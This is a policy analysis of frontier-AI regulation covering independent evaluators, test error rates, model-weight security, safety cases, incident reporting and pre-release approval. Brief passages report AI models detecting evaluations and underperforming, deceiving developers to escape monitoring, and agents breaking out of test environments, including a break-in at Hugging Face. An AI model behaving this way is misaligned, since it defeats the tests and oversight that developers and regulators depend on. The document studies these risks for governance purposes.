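One round of evaluation is rarely enough, because new tools or further training can change what a model can do. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) calls for developers to evaluate a model throughout its lifecycle and to keep checking whether their safeguards work.

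### Who evaluates, and what they may see

Developers run most of these tests themselves. They know their models best but also have the most to lose from a bad result, so most recent laws and proposals add an outside party.

The EU Code is one way for providers of the most advanced models to show that they comply with the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Of the arrangements compared here, only the Code already expects companies to have outsiders test the model itself. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exemptions. A developer needs no external evaluator if the model is already proven comparably safe, or if the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. The second exemption is broad as long as there are few evaluators.

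Under the Code, evaluators should be able to see a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), its logits (the scores it gives to each possible next token) and its activations (the numbers inside it while it processes a text). They should also get the version with the fewest safeguards. An evaluator who can only send requests to the public version sees none of this and may mistake a model's refusal to do a task for an inability to do it.

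Illinois became the first state to require compliance audits of frontier AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From 1 January 2028, a developer above the compute and revenue thresholds used in California's law must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. It must publish the audit report within 30 days but can first remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, and the state receives this redacted copy.

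The compliance audit in the FRONTIER Act shares much of its wording with the Illinois law but adds two useful provisions. Under the U.S. House bill text, auditors would also get access to staff and computer systems, and developers would have to send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy of anything they redact for publication, although a separate clause on audit reports mentions only a redacted version. However, the federal auditor would check only whether developers follow their own frameworks, while the Illinois auditor also checks whether the frameworks and developers' reports meet the law's requirements.

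For the largest developers, the FRONTIER Act would add continuous review by the licensed verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time and would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce to an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer's precautions would have to achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, this means a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier would therefore need to estimate a model's benefits as well as its dangers, and no test described above measures benefits.

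California has so far regulated AI evaluators without requiring developers to use them. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney) describes SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, as the first framework of its kind in the country. The law gives a state agency until 2028 to set criteria for official verifiers, but developers do not have to hire one, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A developer that does can cite the audit if it is later sued over harm from its model, though the audit does not decide the case. A companion law will create a public register of AI auditors by 2029 and bar unregistered auditors from the audits it covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

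Anthropic proposes that an independent evaluator review the developer's risk assessment. The evaluator would read the unredacted risk report, use the company's most capable models, question its staff and publish its own opinion. It would have to say whether the redactions were justified and whether it disagreed with the developer's overall estimate of the risk. Except for confidential information, the developer generally could not restrict what the evaluator published. A developer would therefore find it harder to hide an unfavourable opinion than under the Illinois law, where the developer makes the redactions and no outsider has to comment on them.

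| Arrangement | What the outsider does | What the outsider may see | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Tests the model | Reasoning, internal data, version with fewest safeguards | Already applies to signatories |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits compliance with the law | Necessary materials, unredacted | 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Audits compliance with the framework | Materials, staff and systems | One year after enactment |
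| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Judges whether precautions are sufficient | Unredacted records at any time | Not enacted |
| California SB 813 | Voluntary assessment by an official verifier | Whatever the developer agrees to | Criteria due by 2028 |
| Anthropic's proposal | Reviews the risk assessment | Unredacted reports, best models, answers from staff | Six months after enactment |

Governments also test models themselves, mainly through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, and the UK's AI Security Institute. Developers give both access voluntarily. A government can contribute classified intelligence and experts on biological and nuclear weapons, which no private evaluator can match. Khan warns that workable security clearances and data-sharing arrangements for using this intelligence and expertise in model tests do not yet exist.

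OpenAI proposes requiring the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release, but without a power to block the release. Anthropic would also like a government agency to do this work eventually, perhaps in place of private evaluators.

### The choice of a lenient evaluator

When a developer chooses and pays its own evaluator, the evaluator has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic calls the resulting danger "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding evaluator.

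The rules in Illinois, SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act address the crudest form of this problem by barring developers from making payment depend on the result. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act also prohibit either side from having a financial interest in the other. But an auditor that gives a harsh opinion can still lose next year's contract. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States. If an audit firm earned equal fees from all five and had no other income, losing one would cost it a fifth of its revenue. A large accounting firm would be less exposed because it has thousands of other clients, but it would have fewer AI specialists.

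Anthropic suggests several remedies, which work best together. Developers could pay into a common fund that pays the evaluators, so that no evaluator depends on a single company's money. This does little if each developer still picks its evaluator, because the developer then decides who gets paid. Assigning evaluators at random would prevent this, but it could send a biology expert to a model whose main danger is hacking. An agency would therefore probably have to draw from a list of suitable evaluators. Anthropic would reserve random assignment mainly for high-stakes cases.

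The agency could also rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their published reasoning. This is easier than rating them on accuracy, because catastrophes are rare and a careless evaluator may be lucky for years. But a well-argued report can be wrong, and an evaluator that knows the criteria will write its reports to meet them. Other options are to bar evaluators from taking a job with a developer soon after evaluating it, and to rotate auditors, which Khan mentions as a standard fix.

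Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could revoke a verifier's licence if models that the verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This gives verifiers an incentive to be strict, but the incentive may be too strong, because a verifier can protect itself by recommending every conceivable precaution while the developer pays for them. The bill would also require yearly reports to Congress on whether verifiers remain independent of the AI industry.

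Khan questions whether private evaluators are needed. The US government uses them to check the security of cloud services because there are too many services for officials to assess. Because there are about five developers, she argues, government assessors might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent. She accepts that the workload could grow as companies release more versions and use more models internally. A government evaluator would also need to hire from the developers, since few other people have the skills, and some of those hires would expect to go back.

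### How often a test is wrong

Even an honest and competent evaluator will make mistakes, and two numbers describe them. The detection rate is the share of dangerous models that the test flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of safe models that it flags.

If 5 of 100 models are dangerous, a test that catches 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones will flag, on average, 4 dangerous models and 9.5 safe ones. It misses one dangerous model, and only about 30 percent of its 13.5 flags are correct.

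Because safe models are much more common than dangerous ones, a test that catches 80 percent of dangerous models is right much less than 80 percent of the time when it raises an alarm. If 30 of 100 models were dangerous, the same test would flag 24 of them and 7 safe ones, so 77 percent of its flags would be right, but it would miss 6 dangerous models. As models become more capable, a regulator using an unchanged test might therefore find that a larger share of its alarms are justified while more dangerous models get past it.

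For developers, a false alarm means more testing, extra safeguards or a later release for a safe model. A second test can make false alarms less common, depending on how the regulator combines the results. The table uses the earlier case of 5 dangerous models and assumes that both tests have the same error rates and err independently.

| Rule | Dangerous models flagged | Dangerous models passed | Safe models flagged | Share of flags that are right |
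|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 4 | 1 | 9.5 | 30% |
| Flag a model only if both tests do | 3.2 | 1.8 | 0.95 | 77% |
| Flag a model if either test does | 4.8 | 0.2 | 18.05 | 21% |

If a regulator holds up a model only when both alarms sound, nearly all safe models pass, but so do almost twice as many dangerous ones. Acting on either alarm catches nearly every dangerous model but almost doubles the number of safe models held up. Which rule is better depends on how much harm a dangerous release does compared with a false alarm. If a missed model could kill thousands of people, a regulator would accept many false alarms, and developers would often face delays.

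The assumption that evaluators make independent mistakes is optimistic, because two evaluators who use similar tasks and equally weak elicitation will tend to miss the same model. The second test then adds much less protection than the table shows.

Nobody knows the error rates of these tests. To measure them, researchers would need a collection of models already known to be dangerous or safe, and there is no such collection for catastrophic risks. They can approximate this on a small scale by training a model to have a hidden skill and checking whether testers find it.

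### What the newest models do to the tests

A model's success in a realistic task is usually strong evidence that it has the ability, provided it did not cheat or already know the answer. Failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability. If a model fails 20 independent attempts at a task, its true success rate could be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, another 20 attempts would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one success.

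The model may also fail a task for reasons that apply only during the test. Leading models can often recognise an evaluation, and might then behave more carefully than they would with a customer or perform below their ability. Either would make a dangerous model look safer. The EU Code's elicitation rules therefore require developers to minimise both weak elicitation and deception by the model. This is another reason for the access that the Code grants. An evaluator who can read the chain of thought may see the model mention the test, and fine-tuning can sometimes bring out an ability that the model did not show when asked. Neither method is certain to work. A model's written reasoning, for example, may leave out what influenced its answer.

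Many tasks have also become too easy. A model that fails an easy task probably cannot do a harder one of the same kind, so evaluators could once use a set of easy tasks to rule out danger efficiently. The newest models complete nearly all of them, which neither rules out danger nor proves it. Evaluators must therefore build longer and more realistic tasks, which take more time to create, run and compare with human performance.

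Even an experienced evaluator's measurements can be uncertain. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In 2026, METR reported three incompatible time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A law that tied duties to a model's time horizon would have to specify in great detail how to calculate it, or the developer and the regulator could each choose the figure they preferred.

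More realistic tests can be dangerous. In several evaluations in 2026, including the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in, models reached real systems outside the test environment.

### Too few evaluators

This work requires specialists, who are scarce. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, with additional fees from developers and verifiers. Congress would still have had to appropriate the money. The draft would also have allowed CAISI to pay technical experts above the normal federal salary scale.

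CAISI could employ roughly 125 specialists at $400,000 a year each if it spent half the money on them. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 23 more models will cross 10²⁶ FLOP during 2027. If the specialists did nothing but test these models, each model would get a little over five person-years of work.

The same people would also have to write standards, license verifiers and monitor models already in use. Releases also tend to come in clusters, and five person-years of work cannot always fit into the few weeks before a release. Khan thinks salaries and secure computing facilities would limit CAISI more than the comparatively low cost of running the models.

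A shortage of evaluation staff can weaken a requirement. In OpenAI's proposal, a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed the deadline. Under the EU Code, a developer that cannot find an evaluator is exempt. Anthropic's proposal instead treats an evaluation with too little time or access as a violation, for which an agency could seek penalties. This protects the quality of the evaluation, but a developer might have to wait for a qualified evaluator, and the wait could cost much more than the evaluator's fee.

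### Can a government require a science that is still immature?

Khan objects to OpenAI's proposal mainly because it depends on methods and institutions that do not exist. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure loss of control or a model's contribution to building its successor, and she considers even the methods for hacking and for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons unsettled. There are also few qualified auditors. If Congress overrode state laws before these methods and institutions existed, the state requirements would end before the federal ones could work.

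An official test could also give false confidence. A developer that passes may face less pressure to look for dangers the test does not cover, and a regulator may keep using it because companies have organised their work around it. Khan also worries about who would write the tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its methods with the developers, which would give the companies considerable influence over what counts as dangerous.

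Supporters of the FRONTIER Act answer that a law can require an evaluation without prescribing its method. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, prefers licensed verifiers to detailed technical standards in the statute because practices will change. Fathom, an advocacy group, adds that competing verifiers could improve their methods, and that the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work failed in practice. A mandate would also bring in customers for verifiers, since few firms will hire and train expensive specialists for a service that five companies may choose not to buy.

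This reply is persuasive about staffing but less so about measurement. Competition improves a product when buyers can judge its quality, and a developer looking for a quick approval is a poor judge of rigour. The government would have to judge the verifiers instead, and it would often lack the evidence to do so until something had gone wrong. Public funding for research on test methods would improve measurement more than having more paying customers would.

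The four kinds of evaluation are also immature to different degrees. A compliance audit can borrow much of its method from accounting and information security, and Illinois has allowed about a year and a half between signing its law and the first audits. A review of a risk assessment needs experts who can find weak arguments, but it can start before they agree on a test. Anthropic concedes that no mature system of independent evaluators exists but would still require each developer to engage at least one evaluator within six months. A rule that makes a release depend on a test score needs far better measurements than a compliance audit or a risk assessment review.

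A mandate will mostly develop the kind of expertise it requires companies to pay for. Illinois's mandate will create demand for people who can check a company's records and internal controls, which is useful but will not improve anyone's ability to find a model's hidden hacking skills. No law in force in the United States yet requires an outsider to test the model itself.

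## Proof of security, documentation of dangers, and monitoring

An evaluation that finds a model safe to release usually assumes that customers will reach it through the developer's servers, with the developer's safeguards on. That assumption holds only while nobody else has the weights, so most of the laws and proposals address their theft. They also require developers to document the dangers they find and to monitor the model once it is in use.

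### Why theft defeats the other safeguards

Once a thief runs a stolen copy on other computers, the developer can no longer refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the model. The thief can also remove the model's trained refusals with a little fine-tuning. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues (2024) write that theft would give an attacker a "nearly unrestrained ability" to abuse the model.

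The weights are also easy to carry. At two bytes per parameter, a one-trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Copying it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about four and a half hours. If the developer caps outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights at one megabit per second, the same copy takes about six months, which gives security staff time to notice. Text answers use so little capacity that such a cap need not disturb customers much.

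The protection a developer needs for its model weights depends on who might try to steal them. Nevo and colleagues define five security levels, each matched to a stronger class of attacker. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes level 1 as enough against amateurs, level 3 against criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 5 against a state that has made the company a priority target. Level 2 is meant to stop professional hackers who attack whatever is poorly defended, and level 4 the routine operations of capable intelligence services. Attackers at level 5 have expertise years ahead of anything publicly known, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt at detailed requirements for that level.

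The RAND report also lists 38 distinct ways to attack and estimates which attackers could carry out each one, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report. A developer needs a defence against every route its likely attackers could use, because even excellent network security won't stop a contractor from walking out of the data centre with a drive.

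Training methods are harder to protect than weights, which are a file that a company can lock away. The methods are also in documents, code and people's heads, and an employee can pass some of them on in a short conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* identifies 44 ways to steal such knowledge. California's and New York's laws mention only the weights, whereas Anthropic would extend security testing to "algorithmic secrets".

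### Describing security and demonstrating it

The American state laws require developers to describe their security practices. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that covers its cybersecurity practices for unreleased weights. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same wording. A developer violates these provisions if it publishes nothing, misdescribes its practices or ignores them, but weak security that it describes accurately is not a violation, nor is a theft in itself.

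The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is more specific. It requires each signatory to define a "Security Goal" that states which attackers it intends to keep out. These must include outside criminals and insiders, so the minimum is roughly RAND's level 3, and the company must add any others it expects given what its models can do. The Code also lists measures such as a register of every device that stores the weights, encryption, background checks on staff with access, and isolated environments that stop a model from copying itself out. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the change to the AI Office.

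The Code exempts a model from these security duties once some openly downloadable model is more capable, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. Epoch estimates that open-weight models trail by six or seven months, but the estimate covers only hacking. If the gap is similar for other abilities, a developer could stop giving a model this protection within about a year of releasing it, though the model's successor would still need it.

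A company can describe its security accurately and still have poor security. If its framework allows only 40 employees to reach the weights, each with a hardware key, an inspector who compares the accounts with the staff list may find a 41st account, belonging to a contractor who left in spring. In a penetration test, hired hackers try to break in, perhaps to copy a dummy file stored beside the weights. The company learns of a hole if they succeed, but if they fail it learns only that this team could not get in within, say, three weeks. That is weak evidence about whether an intelligence service could get in with a year to spend and a stock of unpublished software flaws.

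The EU Code calls for frequent attack exercises, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and periodic tests of employees' integrity. It requires an independent security review only if the company's own expertise is inadequate. Anthropic would make penetration tests mandatory, including tests of what an insider could steal. Developers would have to tell a government agency what kinds of problems the testers found and whether they have been able to fix them. Anthropic also suggests trials in which government agencies run the tests, which may be the only way to approximate an attack by a state. The FRONTIER Act leaves the question to the Commerce Department, which would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks.

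Developers would buy much of this protection without any law, because a rival with stolen weights could sell the same product without having paid to develop it. Regulation adds only the cost of protection beyond what they would buy anyway. Developers have less reason to pay for that extra protection themselves, because most of the harm from a biological attack would fall on people other than their shareholders.

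### Four documents

A company writes its safety framework before a new model is finished, and the framework covers all its frontier models. California and New York require developers to review the framework at least once a year and, if they make a material change, to publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

A system card, or model report, describes one model at release. California calls it a transparency report and requires little more from smaller developers than basics such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outsiders were involved.

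The EU's Model Report is much longer. It must contain all test results relevant to the risks, at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test, and the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months. The AI Office should have it by the time the model goes on the market. A developer the Office considers to be acting in good faith may send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later.

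A risk report covers all of a company's models together and estimates the danger that remains after safeguards. Anthropic proposes one every six months. The EU has no separate risk report, but a developer must update the Model Report for its most capable models on the same schedule unless little has changed.

A safety case is a structured argument that a particular model is acceptably safe in a particular use. California and New York do not require one. The closest equivalent in the EU is the part of the Model Report where the developer justifies its view that the risks are acceptable and states what conditions would invalidate that justification.

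### A short safety case

Suppose a developer wants to offer the public a model that knows a great deal of biology. In its tests, novices who used the model without safeguards made clear progress towards producing a dangerous pathogen. The developer therefore cannot argue that the model is harmless. It has to argue that releasing it through the company's own servers does not materially raise the chance of a biological attack that kills many people. (The details and numbers here are invented.)

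| Premise | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Trained biologists gain little from the model | Comparison of experts working with and without it |
| Safeguards block nearly all dangerous help to novices | Attempts by skilled testers to get round them |
| The company detects and bans most people who do get round them | Dangerous conversations planted among real ones; time taken to respond |
| Likely attackers cannot steal the weights | Inspections and penetration tests |
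| These premises will stay true | Monitoring after release; new tests after each change |

If 200 novices a year try to misuse the model and the safeguards stop 95 percent of them, 10 get through. If monitoring catches 90 percent of those in time, one remains. But the 10 are likely to be the most careful of the 200, so the catch rate the developer measured on typical misuse may not apply to them. If monitoring catches only 50 percent of them, five remain. A reviewer should question this catch rate most closely, because the safeguards and the monitoring can each do well in separate tests and still fail against the same people.

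The premise about theft supports the two above it, because if the weights leak, neither the safeguards nor the monitoring protects anyone, and all 200 can get full help. The security evidence also depends on the first premise. A model that gives experts substantial help would interest better-funded attackers, so the company would have to redo that evidence with stronger opponents in mind.

The safety case for a weaker model could rest entirely on the claim that, even without safeguards, the model helps novices no more than a search engine does, and capability tests alone could support that claim. Once tests show that a model helps novices more than that, the developer needs several more kinds of evidence, each of which takes specialists and time to produce.

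### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof matters most when evidence is inconclusive, as in the earlier example of an uplift study whose true effect could be anywhere from 3 to 37 percentage points. Under a rule that demands a convincing safety case, the developer could not release the model until it had better evidence or stronger safeguards. In California, it could publish a summary of the study and release the model, provided its own framework allowed this. The attorney general could obtain a penalty only by showing in court that the company had broken its framework, failed to publish or report something, or made a false or misleading statement. A statement that turns out to be wrong is not a violation if it was reasonable and made in good faith.

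The EU Code falls between the two. A signatory may proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for weak tests and safeguards that might fail. It must explain this determination in writing, but the AI Office does not have to agree before release.

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to satisfy a licensed verifier that their precautions are sufficient. If the government suspended a model, the burden would shift to the Secretary of Commerce, who would have to justify the order at a quick hearing if the developer demanded one, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

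### Redactions and home-made rules

Some secrecy is necessary, because a report that explained exactly which steps in producing a pathogen the model helped with most would be useful to people trying to produce one. California and New York therefore let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the original for five years.

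Khan considers similar categories in OpenAI's proposal "broad enough to absorb almost anything". She recommends that a law specify what each report must contain, require developers to file a confidential full version with a regulator, and name somebody to settle disputes about redactions. In the EU, the AI Office already receives Model Reports without redactions, except where national security law requires them. Anthropic usefully suggests that readers of the public version should judge the overall level of risk much as somebody who has seen everything would.

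Another criticism is that California gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because it penalises them for breaking their own rules. A company that writes "We will not release a model that raises novices' success by more than 10 percentage points" takes on a legal risk that a rival avoids by writing "We will consider further safeguards", which is hard to violate. An auditor checking compliance would pass both companies as long as they kept their word.

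A law can limit this by prescribing part of the framework. The EU Code requires measurable risk levels defined by what a model can do, including at least one level that the model has not yet reached. The FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements could do the same, depending on what the Commerce Department writes. Public criticism helps a little, particularly when a company has to explain why it has loosened a rule.

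Outsiders see only published documents and summaries, so employees are often the only people who would know if a company lied about what it does. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against staff responsible for managing severe risks who report a violation or a serious danger to the authorities. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

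### Watching a model in use

After release, developers typically use a smaller model to check requests and answers for signs of misuse, and staff examine the worst cases. If the smaller model needs 5 percent as much computation as the main one, it adds about 5 percent to the computing cost of every answer for as long as the product is on sale.

The EU Code requires monitoring but leaves the choice of method largely to the company. It suggests collecting complaints, analysing logs in ways that protect privacy, and searching software repositories and known malware for traces of the model. Companies must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Models no riskier than an accepted earlier one are exempt from this access requirement. Companies normally cannot delay publication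 of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

A developer that releases a model's weights openly can still follow public reports and malware but can no longer see ordinary use. NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, notes that running a model locally keeps users' data private and for the same reason limits anyone's ability to monitor misuse.

When only the developer uses a model, no customers can report problems with it. California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule if they inform the office in writing. New York has a similar requirement, but its office must agree to a different schedule. Both states require summaries of assessments, which reveal little about a company that assesses its internal use superficially. The EU's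 Model Report must describe internal uses such as developing other models, but it is due only when the model goes on the market, which may be months after staff began to rely on it. Anthropic's proposed risk reports would cover internal models that are substantially riskier than those on sale, and the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to report catastrophic risks from internal use to the Commerce Department.

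California's law exempts developers' filings on incidents and internal use from public records requests. The state's first anonymised summary of incidents is due from January 2027, and New York's is due a year later. In 2026, outsiders have therefore had to rely on developers' published frameworks and system cards and on companies' own disclosures about incidents. In the EU, companies send Model Reports to the AI Office and need to publish high-level summaries only where this helps to reduce risks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

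### What counts as an incident, and how soon to report it

California and New York define a "critical safety incident" narrowly and in the same words. The theft of a frontier model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that discovers a foreign government has copied its best model may have no duty under this definition to tell either state if nobody has yet been hurt.

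| Rule | Theft of weights | Loss of control | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | If it causes death or injury | If it causes death or injury | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York RAISE Act | If it causes death or injury | If it causes death or injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| EU Code | Counts as a serious cybersecurity breach | Depends on the resulting harm | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
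| FRONTIER Act | Counts | Counts | None given in Trahan's summary |
| Anthropic's proposal | Counts | If it causes death or injury | 15 days |

All four American texts also cover harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. They cover cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

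The EU's deadlines for reporting an incident are two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. A company must report even if its model was only indirectly involved, then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Because the harm need not approach 50 casualties or $1 billion, the AI Office should receive far more reports than the American states do.

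Reporting deadlines also depend on when the count starts. In New York, the 72 hours begin once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A company that reaches that point on Monday morning has until Thursday morning to report, even if its engineers do not confirm the incident until Friday. In California the count starts at discovery, and in the EU it starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds that the Commission expects companies to have tracking procedures in place before an incident occurs.

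Whether the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents counts as an incident depends on how each set of rules defines one. In California, assuming that nobody was hurt and the damage stayed below $1 billion, it would count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls and this had materially increased catastrophic risk. The EU Code requires a company to report a serious cyberattack by its model within five days, at any stage of the model's life. The FRONTIER Act would probably cover the break-in as a loss of control, since Trahan's summary does not mention injury as a condition.

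### One-off, recurring and rising costs

A developer pays some of these costs mostly once, such as those of writing its first framework, setting up reporting channels, building the register of devices and moving the weights to hardware that keeps them encrypted. If it already sells a covered model, it has spent this money before it decides whether to build a better one.

The yearly reviews, quarterly summaries, six-monthly reports and penetration tests are recurring costs, as is New York's levy, which divides the full running costs of the state's oversight office among the large developers. Most of these costs arise at fixed intervals and change little if the company's next model is more capable, but monitoring costs grow with the number of answers the company sells.

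Other costs rise with a model's ability, usually in steps. A model that begins to help novices with biology needs the longer safety case, and one that attracts foreign intelligence services needs stronger security. Developers incur most of the expense with the first model past such a step, because later models can use the same protected data centre. Strict security can also slow researchers down, which is why *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for requirements that preserve productivity.

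Under the EU Code, a developer can skip the external evaluation and the six-monthly updates if its new model scores no higher than an accepted earlier one on the relevant benchmarks and the developer knows of no other reason to think it riskier. The developer of a more capable model that raises the risk has to plan for the full assessment. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations in that assessment.

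## Approval before release: from a waiting period to a licence

The EU's AI Act and the state laws in California, New York and Illinois do not require government consent before a developer releases a frontier model, though officials may receive a report. Proposals to give officials a say in the release range from a request for early access to a full licence. They differ most in what happens if officials do nothing, though under almost all of them the model still goes on sale.

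### Who has to act before a model can ship

The weakest form is notice, where the developer publishes or files information about the model and can release it at the same time. The state laws work this way. So did the discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which required a transparency report before or at release, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

The executive order of 2 June 2026 adds a voluntary period of government access. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the framework gives agencies up to 30 days with a model before the developer shares it with other trusted partners. If a model goes to selected partners first, the review would therefore come well before the public launch. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. However, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and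 Lennett, 2026) reports that the administration used export controls in the same month to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Developers therefore have reason to doubt that they can safely refuse access.

OpenAI's blueprint goes further by making a CAISI evaluation compulsory, though the evaluation could neither block a release nor delay it past a deadline. Ignoring a bad result could still hurt a developer in court. The blueprint, as Khan notes, gives developers no blanket protection from liability for severe harms, and a plaintiff would want to use the evaluation as evidence.

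A 2025 Senate bill would ban releases by developers that refuse to cooperate with federal testing. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a developer would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over any code, training data and weights the department requests. Taking part would meet the condition, regardless of how the model performs. The U.S. Senate text sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day, whereas most of the other bills set maximum fines.

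In September 2026, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill that would have required 45 days of government access. Senator Mark Warner published a bill in July that would create a risk board inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (U.S. Senate, 2026). Warner's bill defines a frontier model as one that performs well at seriously dangerous tasks or "could be modified" to do so. This definition could cover a cheap distilled copy, but it has the practical problems of any capability threshold.

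The American AI Security Act comes closer to a veto. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 10 November. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) their model and information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to check the model for hacking, chemical, biological and radiological dangers. According to MeriTalk, a developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but could also release it if the government missed its deadline.

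Other proposals let developers release models without waiting but allow the government to stop a release. Khan describes Anthropic's June framework as a testing regime, similar to the one for aircraft, in which the government could block or reverse the release of models that fail. The bill that Anthropic has since shown to members of Congress would give the government a narrower power. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which cites Politico, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model. It would need to show a foreseeable, imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable"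 but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

The FRONTIER Act uses a similar definition of harm but lets the Secretary of Commerce act without a judge. Under Section 8 of the U.S. House text, the Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, effective as soon as the developer received it. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger was too imminent. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to decide. The provisional order would lapse within 45 days.

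To extend the restriction, the Secretary would have to make a full written finding and issue a final order, which would last 90 days. One order of each kind could stop a model for up to 135 days. The Secretary could renew the final order any number of times, with a new finding each time. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years. An order could also be much milder than a shutdown, for instance by restricting only certain customers or uses.

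Senators have discussed comparable powers without agreeing on a bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft with a duty of care and a power to block releases. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the Secretary of Commerce might be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled by the end of that month. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles that call for continuous testing by the government and outside groups. *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that she left enforcement open. She may chair the committee from January, when any bills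 Congress has not passed will expire and have to be reintroduced.

Under a full licence, a developer may not release a model until an authority approves it. China already has something close to this for chatbots. Article 17 of its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The filing is formally due within ten working days after launch, but companies generally wait for the authorities to accept it before they open a service to the public. The rules deal mostly with content, such as calls to overthrow the state. Article 2 exempts models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China, so the rules do not address dangerous internal use.

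| Form | Example | Longest wait before release | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | State laws | None | Developer may release |
| Voluntary access | Order of 2 June 2026 | 30 days, if the developer agrees | Developer may release |
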